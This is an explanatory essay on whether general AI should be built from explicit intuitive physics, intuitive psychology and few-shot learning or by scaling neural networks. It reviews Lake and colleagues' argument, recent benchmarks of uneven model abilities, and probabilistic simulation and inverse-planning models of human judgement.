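# Building human-like intelligence from intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and few-shot learning, compared with scaling

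## What the dispute is about

Researchers trying to build general intelligence in machines disagree about how closely to follow the way it develops in people. The argument centres on three human abilities. Intuitive physics is the understanding people have, without formal training, of how objects persist, move, support one another and collide. Intuitive psychology, also called theory of mind, is the everyday understanding that others act on goals and beliefs. Few-shot learning is learning a new concept or task from one or a few examples. Some cognitive scientists would build artificial intelligence (AI) around explicit versions of these abilities. Other researchers expect general-purpose neural networks to develop them, given more data and computing power ("compute"), and a third group wants networks to acquire them through new kinds of training.

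People hardly have to think to judge whether a tower of wooden blocks would fall if someone bumped the table. Just seeing a stack gives a vivid impression of whether it is stable, as Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026) point out in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*. Small children have at least the beginnings of this ability. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Preschool physics* (2018) found that three-year-olds expect a heavy object, but not a light one, to bring down a foam-rubber bridge.

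AI models that take in pictures as well as text can describe such a scene fluently and still get the outcome wrong. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 of them on still pictures of ramps, dominoes and seesaws, asking who would die once someone pushed a ball. The scenes came in pairs that differ in one measurement, by just enough to change whether one person dies. In one pair, a small ball drops into the bucket of a spiked seesaw, which tips if its counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide but stays still if it is 1.50. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures wrong unaided, but got both right when given the calculation that determines the outcome. Across the full test, no unaided model was right more than 75% of the time about the person whose fate differs between the pictures, compared with 50% for a coin flip. With the calculation written out, most of the leading models reached 80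 to 92%.

A three-year-old would probably do no better than guess on Ferrara's scenes, so this result does not show that children outperform the models. Ferrara deliberately set the scenes close to tipping points and did not test people on them. It is also unclear whether people reason deeply when they look at a tower. Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability*, asked children and adults which way a tilted object would fall, and simple geometry, mainly the position of the object's centre, accounted well for their answers. Still, the child's knowledge seems different from the models', because it is rough but comes unprompted, while the models can mostly carry out the right calculation but fail to come up with it.

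The structured route would close that gap by building AI around explicit models of objects, agents and causes, as its supporters think human cognition works. Its best-known statement, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), argues that people can learn so much from so little because of an early grasp of physics and psychology. Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, one of the paper's four authors, has described the goal as a machine that "starts like a baby and learns like a child", in a talk that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences wrote up in November 2025. The work is laborious, and Tenenbaum's colleague Jacob Andreas, who builds probabilistic models of reasoning and planning, said at the same event that researchers would need new tools to do it better and faster.

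The scaling approach is to train general-purpose networks with ever more data and compute, and to build in little knowledge of the world. Its supporters can point to a long record of general methods overtaking hand-designed ones, which the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the Bitter Lesson. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. On the scaling view, a large enough network will learn intuitive physics if good predictions require it, so nobody has to decide in advance that it matters.

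The learned-abilities route aims at the same human abilities as the structured route, but has networks learn them, for instance from video or by trial and error. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company on this idea, argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

The dispute is about which abilities a general intelligence needs and whether engineers must build them in. Supporters of the structured and learned-abilities routes largely agree on the first question and disagree on the second. Supporters of scaling see little need to settle the first, and answer no to the second. The positions overlap, though, because Lake and colleagues leave open whether babies are born with intuitive physics or learn it in their first months, and they allow that future neural networks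 might learn it too. They insist only that the abilities come early and speed up the learning that follows. Evidence that infants learn to track hidden objects would therefore weaken their position less than it might seem to.

### The basic ideas

A neural network is a web of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection that carried it, adds up the results and passes on an output. The network takes in data, such as the pixels of a picture of stacked blocks, and outputs an answer, such as "falls" or "stands". The smallest possible network has a single weight, w. Suppose it estimates the chance that the top block will fall as w times x, where x is the share of that block that sticks out past the one beneath it. If w = 0.5 and x = 0.6, the estimate is 0.3.

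Training by gradient descent improves a network's weights a little at a time. A toy network might estimate whether the top block of a tower will fall by multiplying the fraction of the block with nothing under it by a single weight, w. If that fraction is 0.6 and w is 0.5, the estimate is 0.3. The block falls because more than half of it is unsupported, so the right answer is 1 and the squared error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the error changes with w, which here is 2 × (0.3 − 1) × 0.6 = −0.84. The negative slope means that a slightly larger w gives a smaller error. Increasing w by a tenth of the slope's size takes it to 0.584, which raises the estimate to 0.35 and reduces the error to 0.42. Training repeats this over many examples. The toy network could never learn that the outcome changes suddenly at one half, because its estimate rises in a straight line.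 Real networks can learn such changes because they have layers of units with nonlinear outputs. They also have far more weights. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, compared with one in the toy network.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a large language model (LLM) learns to predict text. After "she bumped the table and the tower", for example, it learns to give "fell" a high probability and "sang" a low one. By training on much of the internet and many digitised books, the model stores a lot of knowledge in its weights. Developers then refine it with human feedback and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. After that, they freeze the weights.

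If every tower that fell in a learner's first ten examples was both red and lopsided, "red towers fall" and "lopsided towers fall" fit those examples equally well. The learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these rules to the other. Some of that bias can come from the learner's design. For example, a convolutional network, which is common in image recognition, applies the same small filter all over a picture, so it tends to treat a block on the left like a block on the right. The rest can come from earlier training.

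A bad bias shows when the task changes slightly. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to shift a misplaced top block back to the middle of its tower, and it scored 19.999 out of a possible 20. On pictures in which the misplaced block lay on the floor beside the tower, it scored −0.15, although the problem differed only in the size of the shift. The model had evidently learned something narrower than "move the block to the middle". It has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the result illustrates the idea but is weaker evidence about the state of the art.

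A generative model describes how data come about, so it can be used to produce new cases as well as judge old ones. For the foam bridge, a tiny generative model could consist of three probabilities: one box in five is heavy, heavy boxes crush the bridge nine times in ten, and light ones crush it one time in twenty. Drawing a box at random, and then drawing what happens to the bridge using the probability for that box's weight, produces an imagined case.

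Bayesian inference uses such a model to reason from the outcome back to the cause. It revises the probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence. Suppose a child sees a wrapped box crush the bridge and wonders whether the box is heavy. A heavy box and a collapse occur together with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a light box and a collapse with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The chance that this box is heavy therefore rises from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. A network could also learn to map pictures of crushed bridges straight to the label "heavy", but as Lake and colleagues note, nobody could use it directly to generate new examples or answer other questions about the data.

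A world model is an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change, including after an action. Quanta Magazine, which traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943, gives the example that people use a world model to know not to step in front of a moving train without trying it first. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes what happens without one. In an AI-generated video, a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and when the camera pans back, the love seat has become a sofa.

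Programmers can write a world model by hand, as they do for the physics of a video game. A neural network may also form one without being programmed to, but the evidence for this is mixed. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which a network was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, yet its internal activity came to represent the board. In a later study, networks gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York City, but their internal map of the city contained many impossible routes.

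### From the child-machine to the language model

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described both sides of the argument. He estimated that sixty people programming for fifty years might produce a machine that could converse like an adult. As a faster method, he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He also considered the opposite design, a child-machine with a complete system of logical inference built in, and did not choose between the two. He had taught one simple machine a few things by reward and punishment, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

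Symbolic AI, which led the field for decades, took the built-in option much further by representing knowledge as symbols and explicit rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their General Problem Solver of 1961 as both a program and a theory of how people solve problems, and they tested that theory. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out anything the doctors could not put into words.

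Neural networks had a false start in the same years. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections, but by 1971 rule-writing had displaced that approach. In the 1980s psychologists revived neural networks as models of the mind. The larger comeback began in 2012, when a network with many layers nearly halved the best previous error rate on the most challenging object-recognition test of the time.

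Lake and colleagues wrote in the middle of that comeback. They circulated their article in 2016 and published it in 2017, the year a team at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. OpenAI scaled the transformer up from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-3, and then reached the general public with ChatGPT. Tenenbaum (2026) writes in *Language Is Not All You Need* that cognitive science and AI had until then made slow but steady progress together. LLMs upended that and attracted huge investment on the bet that patterns in language, at sufficient scale, might be enough.

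The systems that came out of this bet are very capable. In December 2026 the best models work for long stretches without supervision, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Driverless cars, which run on other kinds of network, have covered more than 200 million miles. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models six tests designed for children aged 5 to 12. Two commercial models, since overtaken by newer ones, made no mistakes on the mathematics questions in the comparison, but every model was roughly at chance on mental rotation, which involves telling a turned shape from its mirror image. Lists of such failures go out of date quickly. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues note that earlier vision models struggled to count the objects in a picture, and that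 newer ones have narrowed that gap with people.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

In 1974 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky refused to separate explaining how people think from designing a machine that thinks, because the theories in both areas were still too weak for the distinction to be useful. The distinction matters now because a result can count as a success at one of these goals and a failure at the other.

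A model meant to explain the human mind needs to make the mistakes people make. Tan and colleagues compared AI models with 1,547 children in Colombia, Canada and Germany, looking at how many wrong answers each gave and which ones. On several tasks, the smaller, less accurate models matched the younger children's errors better, so a more accurate model can be less useful to a psychologist who studies six-year-olds.

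Someone who wants capable AI does not have to copy how people learn. Lake and colleagues cite a textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher interviewed by Transformer, suspects that people may be better only at learning what is relevant in the human world. A built-in feel for faces, for example, may not help predict how a protein folds.

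Building AI that is like us is a third aim, and high scores alone do not show that anyone has achieved it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, had video models watch the start of 1,200 simulated scenes and predict whether two objects would touch. The best model was right 73.2% of the time and people 74.2%. Yet the model's majority verdict differed from the human majority on 26.4% of the scenes, while two halves of the human group differed on only 4.8%. The model did better than people when objects were linked together, and worse with dominoes. The 4.8% figure somewhat understates human disagreement, because a majority vote among dozens of people hides individual differences. Two judges of that accuracy whose mistakes were unrelated would disagree on about 39% of scenes, so the model and the people shared some errors, but a person who relied on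 this model because of its score would still be surprised by it about one time in four.

The structured route draws on all three aims, and its critics do not always say which one they are attacking. Lake and colleagues call it perfectly reasonable to develop AI without human inspiration, and say their article has little to do with such work. An LLM that proves theorems by reasoning in an alien way gives some reason to doubt their claim that reverse-engineering the mind will keep advancing AI, but it is not evidence against their account of how people learn.

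## The case for starting from human core abilities

Lake and colleagues contrast two views of learning. The first treats learning as pattern recognition. Given enough labelled pictures, for example, a system finds regularities that let it label new ones. The second treats learning as building a model of what is in the world and what causes what. The learner can use this model to explain an event, imagine how it might have gone otherwise, or plan. They think people do both, but that model-building accounts for the speed and flexibility of human learning. In their view, the best-known neural networks of the time mostly recognised patterns. Lake and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks.

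### Characters and Frostbite

The Characters Challenge is to learn a new handwritten character as people do. Neural networks could already read handwritten digits about as well as people, but they had trained on some 6,000 examples of each digit. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar character can recognize other people's versions of it. They can also write new versions, divide the character into pen strokes and, after seeing a few related characters, invent another in the same style. Lake and colleagues take these extra abilities as a sign that the person has learned how the character is made as well as what it looks like.

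After training on five other alphabets, the best networks still made errors on 25% of the one-example tests, compared with 5% for people. After 30 alphabets, they still made two to three times as many errors as people, although most people have seen only the equivalent of a few hundred characters in their lives. The researchers' system, which represents each character as a small program for drawing it, matched people after five alphabets. They acknowledge building in some of the knowledge it relied on.

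Frostbite is a 1983 Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out, while avoiding birds and bears. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned to play Atari games from only the screen and the score. It matched or beat a professional games tester on 29 of 49 games, but did badly at Frostbite. The figures below compare practice time with performance. They come from Lake and colleagues or are calculated from the scores they report.

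| Player | Practice at Frostbite | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | about 2 hours | 100% |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| Improved DQN | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| Improved DQN | 116 hours | 19% |
| Improved DQN | 231 hours | 46% |
| Two of the paper's authors | 15 to 20 minutes | 155% and 180% |

A later version of the DQN reached 96%, so the networks' real weakness was how much practice they needed. The authors' own scores are only informal evidence. They come from single sessions played after watching two minutes of expert video, whereas the professional's score is an average over 30 sessions.

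The paper gives flexibility as much weight as learning speed. Someone who has learned Frostbite could try to get the lowest possible score, touch every ice floe exactly once, or beat a friend by just a little to spare the friend's feelings. The DQN would need retraining for each of these goals. Lake and colleagues did not test people on them, but their conjecture that a competent player could switch goals with little or no new learning is hard to doubt.

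### What each ingredient is for

Lake and colleagues propose six ingredients that would let a machine learn in this way. They call the first two, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, "start-up software" because children have them before they learn tasks like playing Frostbite.

Intuitive physics gives the learner objects to think about. A player sees a bird flying across the screen, while the DQN probably registers only changing pixels, so the player does not have to relearn the game if the bird changes colour. Intuitive psychology lets the learner learn by watching others. If an expert keeps dodging the birds, the best explanation is that the expert thinks they are dangerous, so a beginner can learn that they are dangerous without losing a life.

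Reasoning about goals and beliefs also handles situations that a list of visual cues would not cover. Suppose one person is walking towards a box and another blocks the way. The second person seems to be hindering the first, but is protecting them if the box contains something harmful and the first person does not know it. A system that relied on cues would need a new exception for each such case, while one that represents what people want and know could work out whether someone is hindering or protecting.

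The next three ingredients are for building new models. The first, causality, helps a learner work out which features matter and why they go together. Wood and money both burn, but "flammable" is more central to the idea of wood because of what people use wood for. The paper also shows photo captions generated by a neural network, which often named the main objects correctly but missed the forces at work or what the people were thinking.

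Compositionality means making new ideas from familiar parts. Someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can understand it as two wheels joined by a platform, with a post and handlebars. Learning-to-learn means using earlier tasks to speed up later ones. A Frostbite player who meets the polar bear for the first time will probably avoid it, because most of the other animals in the game are harmful. People can also learn from earlier characters how much a character usually varies between writers, which they can't learn from a single example.

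The sixth ingredient, fast approximate inference, makes up for a weakness of the other five. Rich models are slow to use because a system usually cannot check every possible explanation of what it sees, yet people take in a new scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues suggest that a neural network could learn from many completed inferences to produce a likely answer directly. They also think people store the results of past planning as habits. Their design therefore includes neural networks, partly to make explicit models fast enough to use.

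### The argument and its weakest step

The reasoning can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn many everyday tasks from far less experience than machines need, and adapt more easily when the task changes.
2. They can do this because they build causal models of the world, and do not rely only on matching patterns.
3. Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology are the earliest of these models, and later learning builds on them.
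4. A machine without such models will learn more slowly or generalise less well.
5. AI that is meant to learn as people do should therefore have these models, and ways of building new ones quickly.

The two challenges support the first premise well, at least for the systems of 2016, but they support the fourth much less directly. The DQN lacked an explicit model of objects and learned slowly, but that does not show that it learned slowly because it lacked the model. The character-drawing system is better evidence, because it had causal knowledge and learned from one example. Still, it worked in a single narrow domain, with structure its designers had chosen for it.

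One common objection was that the comparison is unfair because an adult has had years of experience before playing Frostbite. Lake and colleagues agree that people start with much more knowledge, and reply that this is why machines need a richer starting point too. Their argument works whether that starting point comes from evolution or from the first months of life.

Lake and colleagues write that building the core abilities from scratch by gradient descent "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data is available". Some researchers hoped that enough data, varied tasks and computing power would do for networks what evolution did for people. Lake and colleagues answer that evolution could try out different brain structures over millions of years, whereas gradient descent only adjusts the weights within a structure that researchers have already fixed.

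The testable prediction is that a generic network of fixed design, trained by gradient descent alone, will not develop general concepts of objects, forces, agents and goals, however much data it gets. The authors said they were "not sure" it was realistic to hope that such a network would, so if the prediction clearly failed, it would damage their case, but they had not firmly committed to it.

Correct answers on familiar kinds of scene would not be enough to refute the case for starting from core abilities. Lake and colleagues accept that a network trained on a huge number of examples might imitate an infant's social reasoning without having the concepts behind it. They suggest testing networks in changed situations. For example, a network that has learned to predict how balls bounce in a box should also be able to predict what happens with more objects, other shapes, and a box tilted relative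 to gravity.

LLMs make the prediction harder to judge. They learn by gradient descent within a fixed design, on far more data than anyone used in 2016. But they learn largely from text written by people who already understand objects and goals, so an LLM that passed such tests would not show that a network could form these concepts from experience like an infant's.

### "Growing up" and "scaling up"

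Tenenbaum's 2026 essay restates the case for starting from core abilities, now that LLMs dominate the field. He argues that the scaling approach starts with simple mechanisms for finding predictive patterns, in the hope that world models, reasoning and even morality will emerge. He would start with an agent that can already model its surroundings and choose sensibly, then add language, following the order in which children develop.

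Tenenbaum uses "choosing sensibly" to mean estimating what each possible action could lead to, how likely each result is, and how its benefits compare with its drawbacks. He gives the mouse as an example of an animal that works this way. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a crumb is worth 10 points to a mouse, the mouse has a 90% chance of getting it, and running across the floor takes away 2 points, the run is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 points. A mouse has no language and a brain about a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet it handles unfamiliar physical situations well enough that good mousetraps are hard to design.

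The essay makes a stronger claim than the 2017 paper about what is innate. Tenenbaum writes that the capacities to model the world and act on the model exist from the start and do not simply emerge from learning to predict images and sounds. Evidence that infants acquire these capacities through prediction would therefore weaken his present position more than the earlier one. Evidence that infants learn particular facts about objects would weaken it less, because he thinks the innate part is mainly the capacity to make and use models.

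He says his approach is "not nearly as far along" as the industry's, and he calls scaling a bet worth pursuing for anyone with a trillion dollars. He argues for funding his approach as well, partly because LLMs' abilities are so uneven.

### Do the uneven abilities last?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, named this unevenness "jagged intelligence" in 2024. He wrote that a person's abilities tend to improve together from birth to adulthood, whereas an LLM can be excellent at one task and hopeless at another that looks easier. The Indian Express article *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, from April 2026, describes chatbots that told a man to walk when he asked whether to walk or drive his car to a repair shop 50 metres away.

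A similar question, about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to wash a car, spread online in February 2026. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, 42 of 53 models said to walk when asked once. A later study of six open models found that the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the goal of washing the car. This is close to what Lake and colleagues mean by matching a pattern without modelling the situation, although IBM commented that the episode also reflects the question's ambiguity.

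Tenenbaum's examples come from mathematics and games. OpenAI's o1 model scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high-school students on the AIME, a hard national contest, but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, in December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders (about eight to ten years old).

The tic-tac-toe example is now out of date. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. Most of the smaller models they tested still made four to twelve mistakes per hundred moves.

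They also disguised tic-tac-toe as a number game. Players took turns claiming numbers, and the first to hold three that added up to a set total won, which is equivalent to playing tic-tac-toe on a magic square. In one version, a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, mentioned tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries, yet 99% of its moves were optimal. It seems to have relied more on the rules than on memory, which a pure pattern-matcher should find difficult. Two other small models played clearly worse at the same disguised game.

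The three leading models lost all ten of their Connect Four games against a program that tries thousands of random continuations before each move. Many casual human players would probably lose to it too, so the LLMs did not fail at an easy task.

The grade-school result is harder to check because Tenenbaum does not name the contest. It may be the Mathematical Kangaroo, an international competition with problems for each age group. *M3Kang* (2026), which uses Kangaroo problems to test AI, notes that the easier picture problems mostly test visual understanding, while the harder ones need more abstract reasoning. If this is the contest, GPT-5.2 may have lost marks because of poor vision rather than weak mathematics. That would fit the children's tests described earlier, on which the best models did well at mathematics but not at mental rotation.

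Other visual tests from around that time gave similar results. R&D World reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes a test in which image generators had to draw their answers, for instance by tracing a path. Nano Banana Pro got 18.3% right. The researchers suggest that the exact curve of a line or the position of a crossing is hard to put into words without losing information.

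Defenders of scaling can reply that well-known failures rarely last. In 2021, OpenAI researchers celebrated when a model scored 55% on a test of simple maths problems, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts. Two years later the same test was easy for the company's top model, and by October 2026 its models were solving problems that no mathematician had solved. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that the average score across its mathematics tests had risen from 45% to 84% in a year. Karpathy says that many of the mistakes people laugh at come from old, free versions of the models.

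Developers can also fix a particular weakness through training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 that forfeited 121 of 160 games of tic-tac-toe by making illegal or unreadable moves. After reinforcement learning on single moves, it forfeited none and drew all 16 of its games against a small commercial model.

This reply refutes any claim that LLMs cannot learn the task. It is weaker against Tenenbaum's broader claim that scaling will keep producing gaps in unexpected places. Leading models still made mistakes on Ferrara's domino scenes in late 2026, so some gaps remain.

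Karpathy explains the unevenness differently. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that he thinks models improve fastest where a program can check their answers, as in mathematics and coding. That explains why those skills improved so quickly, but a program can check a tic-tac-toe move or a clock reading just as easily. Developers may have had little reason to train models on those tasks. People need some practice too, but a child can usually learn tic-tac-toe in a few minutes from an explanation and a couple of games.

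## How intuitive physics and psychology are written as programs

Researchers at MIT had already written programs for intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, and compared them with people's judgements, when Lake and colleagues argued for giving machines both. The physics program predicts what a scene will do next. The psychology program infers what someone wants and believes from their movements. Both are probabilistic programs, meaning their code includes random choices, so each run produces one way that events might go. Researchers can also run them in reverse to find which choices best explain what happened.

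### Simulating a tower of blocks

Video games use a physics engine to make objects fall and collide believably without keeping the player waiting. The engine takes each object's position, shape, weight and speed, works out where everything will be a fraction of a second later, and repeats. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people understand physical scenes using an approximate mental version of such an engine that allows for uncertainty.

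Simulating motion in small steps avoids equations that soon become impossible to solve. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues point out in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* that no formula predicts what happens when three objects collide, yet people stack dishes and pour drinks without trouble. Memory alone would not be enough either. Averaging over just 50 remembered examples matches people at telling which of two colliding objects is heavier, but blocks can form so many different towers that nobody has seen examples close to all of them.

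The model predicts whether a tower will fall in three steps:

1. Draw one possible version of the scene. The program shifts each block slightly from its true position, because nobody sees positions exactly, and may add a small push, such as a breeze or a knock.
2. Run the physics engine on that version for a short time and record which blocks fall.
3. Repeat with new random shifts and pushes, then average the results. For this question, the output is the average share of blocks that fell.

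A block that sticks out past the one beneath it by 0.4 of its width stays put, because it would topple only if the overhang passed 0.5. If the noise in people's perception of the overhang has a standard deviation of 0.1, one simulation might use an overhang of 0.43, where the block stays, and another 0.52, where it falls. The tipping point is one standard deviation above the true overhang, and about 16% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 16% of the simulations end in a fall. With an overhang of 0.3 the figure would be 2%, and with 0.49 it would be 46%.

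These small risks add up in a tall tower. If each of nine joints had an independent 16% chance of giving way, at least one would fail in 79% of runs, even if the real tower were stable. Battaglia and colleagues included one such delicately balanced tower in their tests. It stands when the engine runs on the exact positions but falls in almost every noisy run, and people rated it one of the least stable in the set.

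### How well the simulations predict people

In the first experiment, 13 people rated each of 60 ten-block towers six times on a seven-point scale, and saw after each rating whether the tower fell. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the model's, where 1 means the two rise and fall perfectly together and 0 means they are unrelated. A version of the model without noise, which always gives the physically correct outcome, had a correlation of only 0.64. People were right just 66% of the time, so a model has to be wrong about the same towers to match them. They did not improve with practice, and ten other people who never saw the outcomes gave nearly the same average ratings.

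Battaglia and colleagues chose the noise levels that best fitted these ratings, a blur of about a fifth of a block's shorter side and pushes about as strong as a light tap. For a harder test, they kept the same blur and engine but asked people a different question. Each comparison model in the table is the same program with one kind of information removed.

| Question | Full model's correlation with people | Comparison model |
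|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 without noise |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 without noise |
| Will it fall, if some blocks are ten times heavier? | 0.80 | 0.63 with equal weights |
| Which way will it fall, if some blocks are ten times heavier? | 0.78 | 0.41 with equal weights |
| Which colour falls off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 without the table's barriers |
| Which colour falls, if an arrow shows the bump's direction? | 0.86 | 0.64 without the table's barriers |

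The bumped-table task differs most from the original question. Ten people looked at tables holding red and yellow blocks, imagined a bump hard enough to knock at least one block to the floor, and judged which colour was more likely to fall. The 60 scenes combined 12 arrangements of blocks with five tables, four of which had low barriers on some edges. The researchers made the simulated push stronger and had the program calculate the share of fallen blocks that were red. They kept the physics the same, and the model fit people's judgments almost as well as it had for the original question.

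The evidence that people used the arrow is weaker than the evidence that they took the barriers into account. Ignoring the arrow lowered the model's correlation only from 0.86 to 0.82, a gap that could be due to chance. But when the same scene appeared with two different arrows, the model predicted fairly well how people's answers would shift.

Tenenbaum stresses that the model can be applied immediately to new tasks without training on each one. That is true of the engine, but the researchers did some of the adapting themselves by deciding what the program should count and matching its bumps to those participants had seen in practice rounds. A person who hears a new question has to work out alone what to imagine and what to look for.

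The researchers also tried to predict people's answers from visible features of the scenes, such as the number, height and positions of the blocks. This always worked less well, and they had to choose new features for each experiment. The results are evidence against people using simple rules of thumb, but they don't rule out that people's judgments work like a large trained network. Some psychologists also doubt that people simulate at all.

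If people do simulate, they seem to run only a few simulations per judgement. Battaglia and colleagues estimated roughly three to seven, based on how much people's answers varied from one viewing to the next, since answers that rest on fewer simulations should vary more. Someone who ran five simulations of the overhanging block would see no fall in any of them 42% of the time, so the same person could call the block safe on one occasion and risky on another.

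### Other questions for the same engine

A program can also use the engine to infer hidden properties, such as weight. The reasoning is the same as for the wrapped box that crushed the foam bridge, except that the probabilities come from simulations. If a tower usually stands in simulations where the purple blocks are heavy and usually falls in those where the green blocks are heavy, seeing it stand suggests that the purple blocks are heavy. Smith and colleagues report that people make such inferences from towers and revise them as they see more examples.

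To judge whether one billiard ball caused another to drop into a pocket, the program simulates the scene again without the first ball. The higher the probability it gives that the second ball would have missed, the more strongly people say that the first ball caused the outcome.

Some scenes need more than the tower program contains. To match people's predictions about a ball bouncing behind a screen, the program must nudge the ball at random as it moves and whenever it hits a wall, in addition to representing uncertainty about its starting position. Liquids need a different simulator. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* treats a liquid as many interacting particles, with stronger forces between them for honey than for water. Its predictions of how much liquid would land in a bucket came close to people's.

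### Working out a goal from movements

Planning finds actions that reach a given goal. Inverse planning does the reverse, inferring from the actions which goal would make them sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum wrote this as a program with two parts in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

One part of the program describes how someone with a given goal behaves. Each step carries a penalty, and the value of an action is minus the total penalty for reaching the goal when starting with that action. Because people do not always take the best route, the program uses the softmax rule, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(β × value), where e is about 2.718. If β is zero, the person moves at random. The larger β is, the more reliably they take the best route.

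The other part is Bayes' rule, the formula behind the inference about the wrapped box, with goals as the hypotheses:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

A woman stands halfway along a corridor, five steps from the kitchen at one end and five from the front door at the other. She is equally likely to want either, each step has a cost of 1, and β is 1. If she wants the kitchen, getting there takes 5 steps if she sets off towards it and 7 if she sets off the wrong way, because she has to retrace her first step. The softmax weights are e^−5 and e^−7, a ratio of about 7.4 to 1, so she has an 88% chance of stepping towards the kitchen and a 12% chance of stepping away. If she wants the door, the two chances swap. After one step towards the kitchen, the probability that she wants to go there is therefore 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 88%. A second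 step multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to about 55 to 1, or 98%. If she then took a step back, the probability would return to 88%. With β at 0.5, the first step would have raised it only to 73%.

In a maze, the routes someone does not take are also evidence of their goal. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of an alien moving towards one of three marked goals, and paused each animation before the alien arrived. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the alien walked round the wall although the gap was a shortcut to goal B, people rated B as less likely. If the wall had no gap, the same path left them unsure, because an alien heading for B would also have had to go round.

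Across 99 animations, the best version of the program correlated 0.97 with people's ratings. But a simple rule that ignores planning and assumes the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards reached 0.96. The difference came mainly from a small group of animations in which the latest moves fitted two goals equally well but the earlier route favoured one of them. In those cases people took the whole route into account, as the program does.

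The simple rule did much worse when 23 people watched an alien's earlier journeys and then predicted its route from a new starting point. If the alien had repeatedly made a detour through the same spot, people expected it to go there again. A version of the program that allows for stops along the way correlated 0.96 with people's predictions. The simple rule correlated only 0.54, even after the researchers had extended it to make predictions.

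However, no single version of inverse planning fitted people best in all three experiments. The version that lets the alien change its mind did better in two of them but scored only 0.54 on predicting new routes, where the version with stops along the way did best. The fit therefore depends partly on which kinds of goal the researchers let the program consider.

### Adding beliefs

The alien in these mazes could see everything, but people often act on incomplete or wrong beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to include such beliefs. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. A second parking spot, hidden behind a building, may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck, sees the Lebanese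 one round the corner, and goes back to the Korean truck. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

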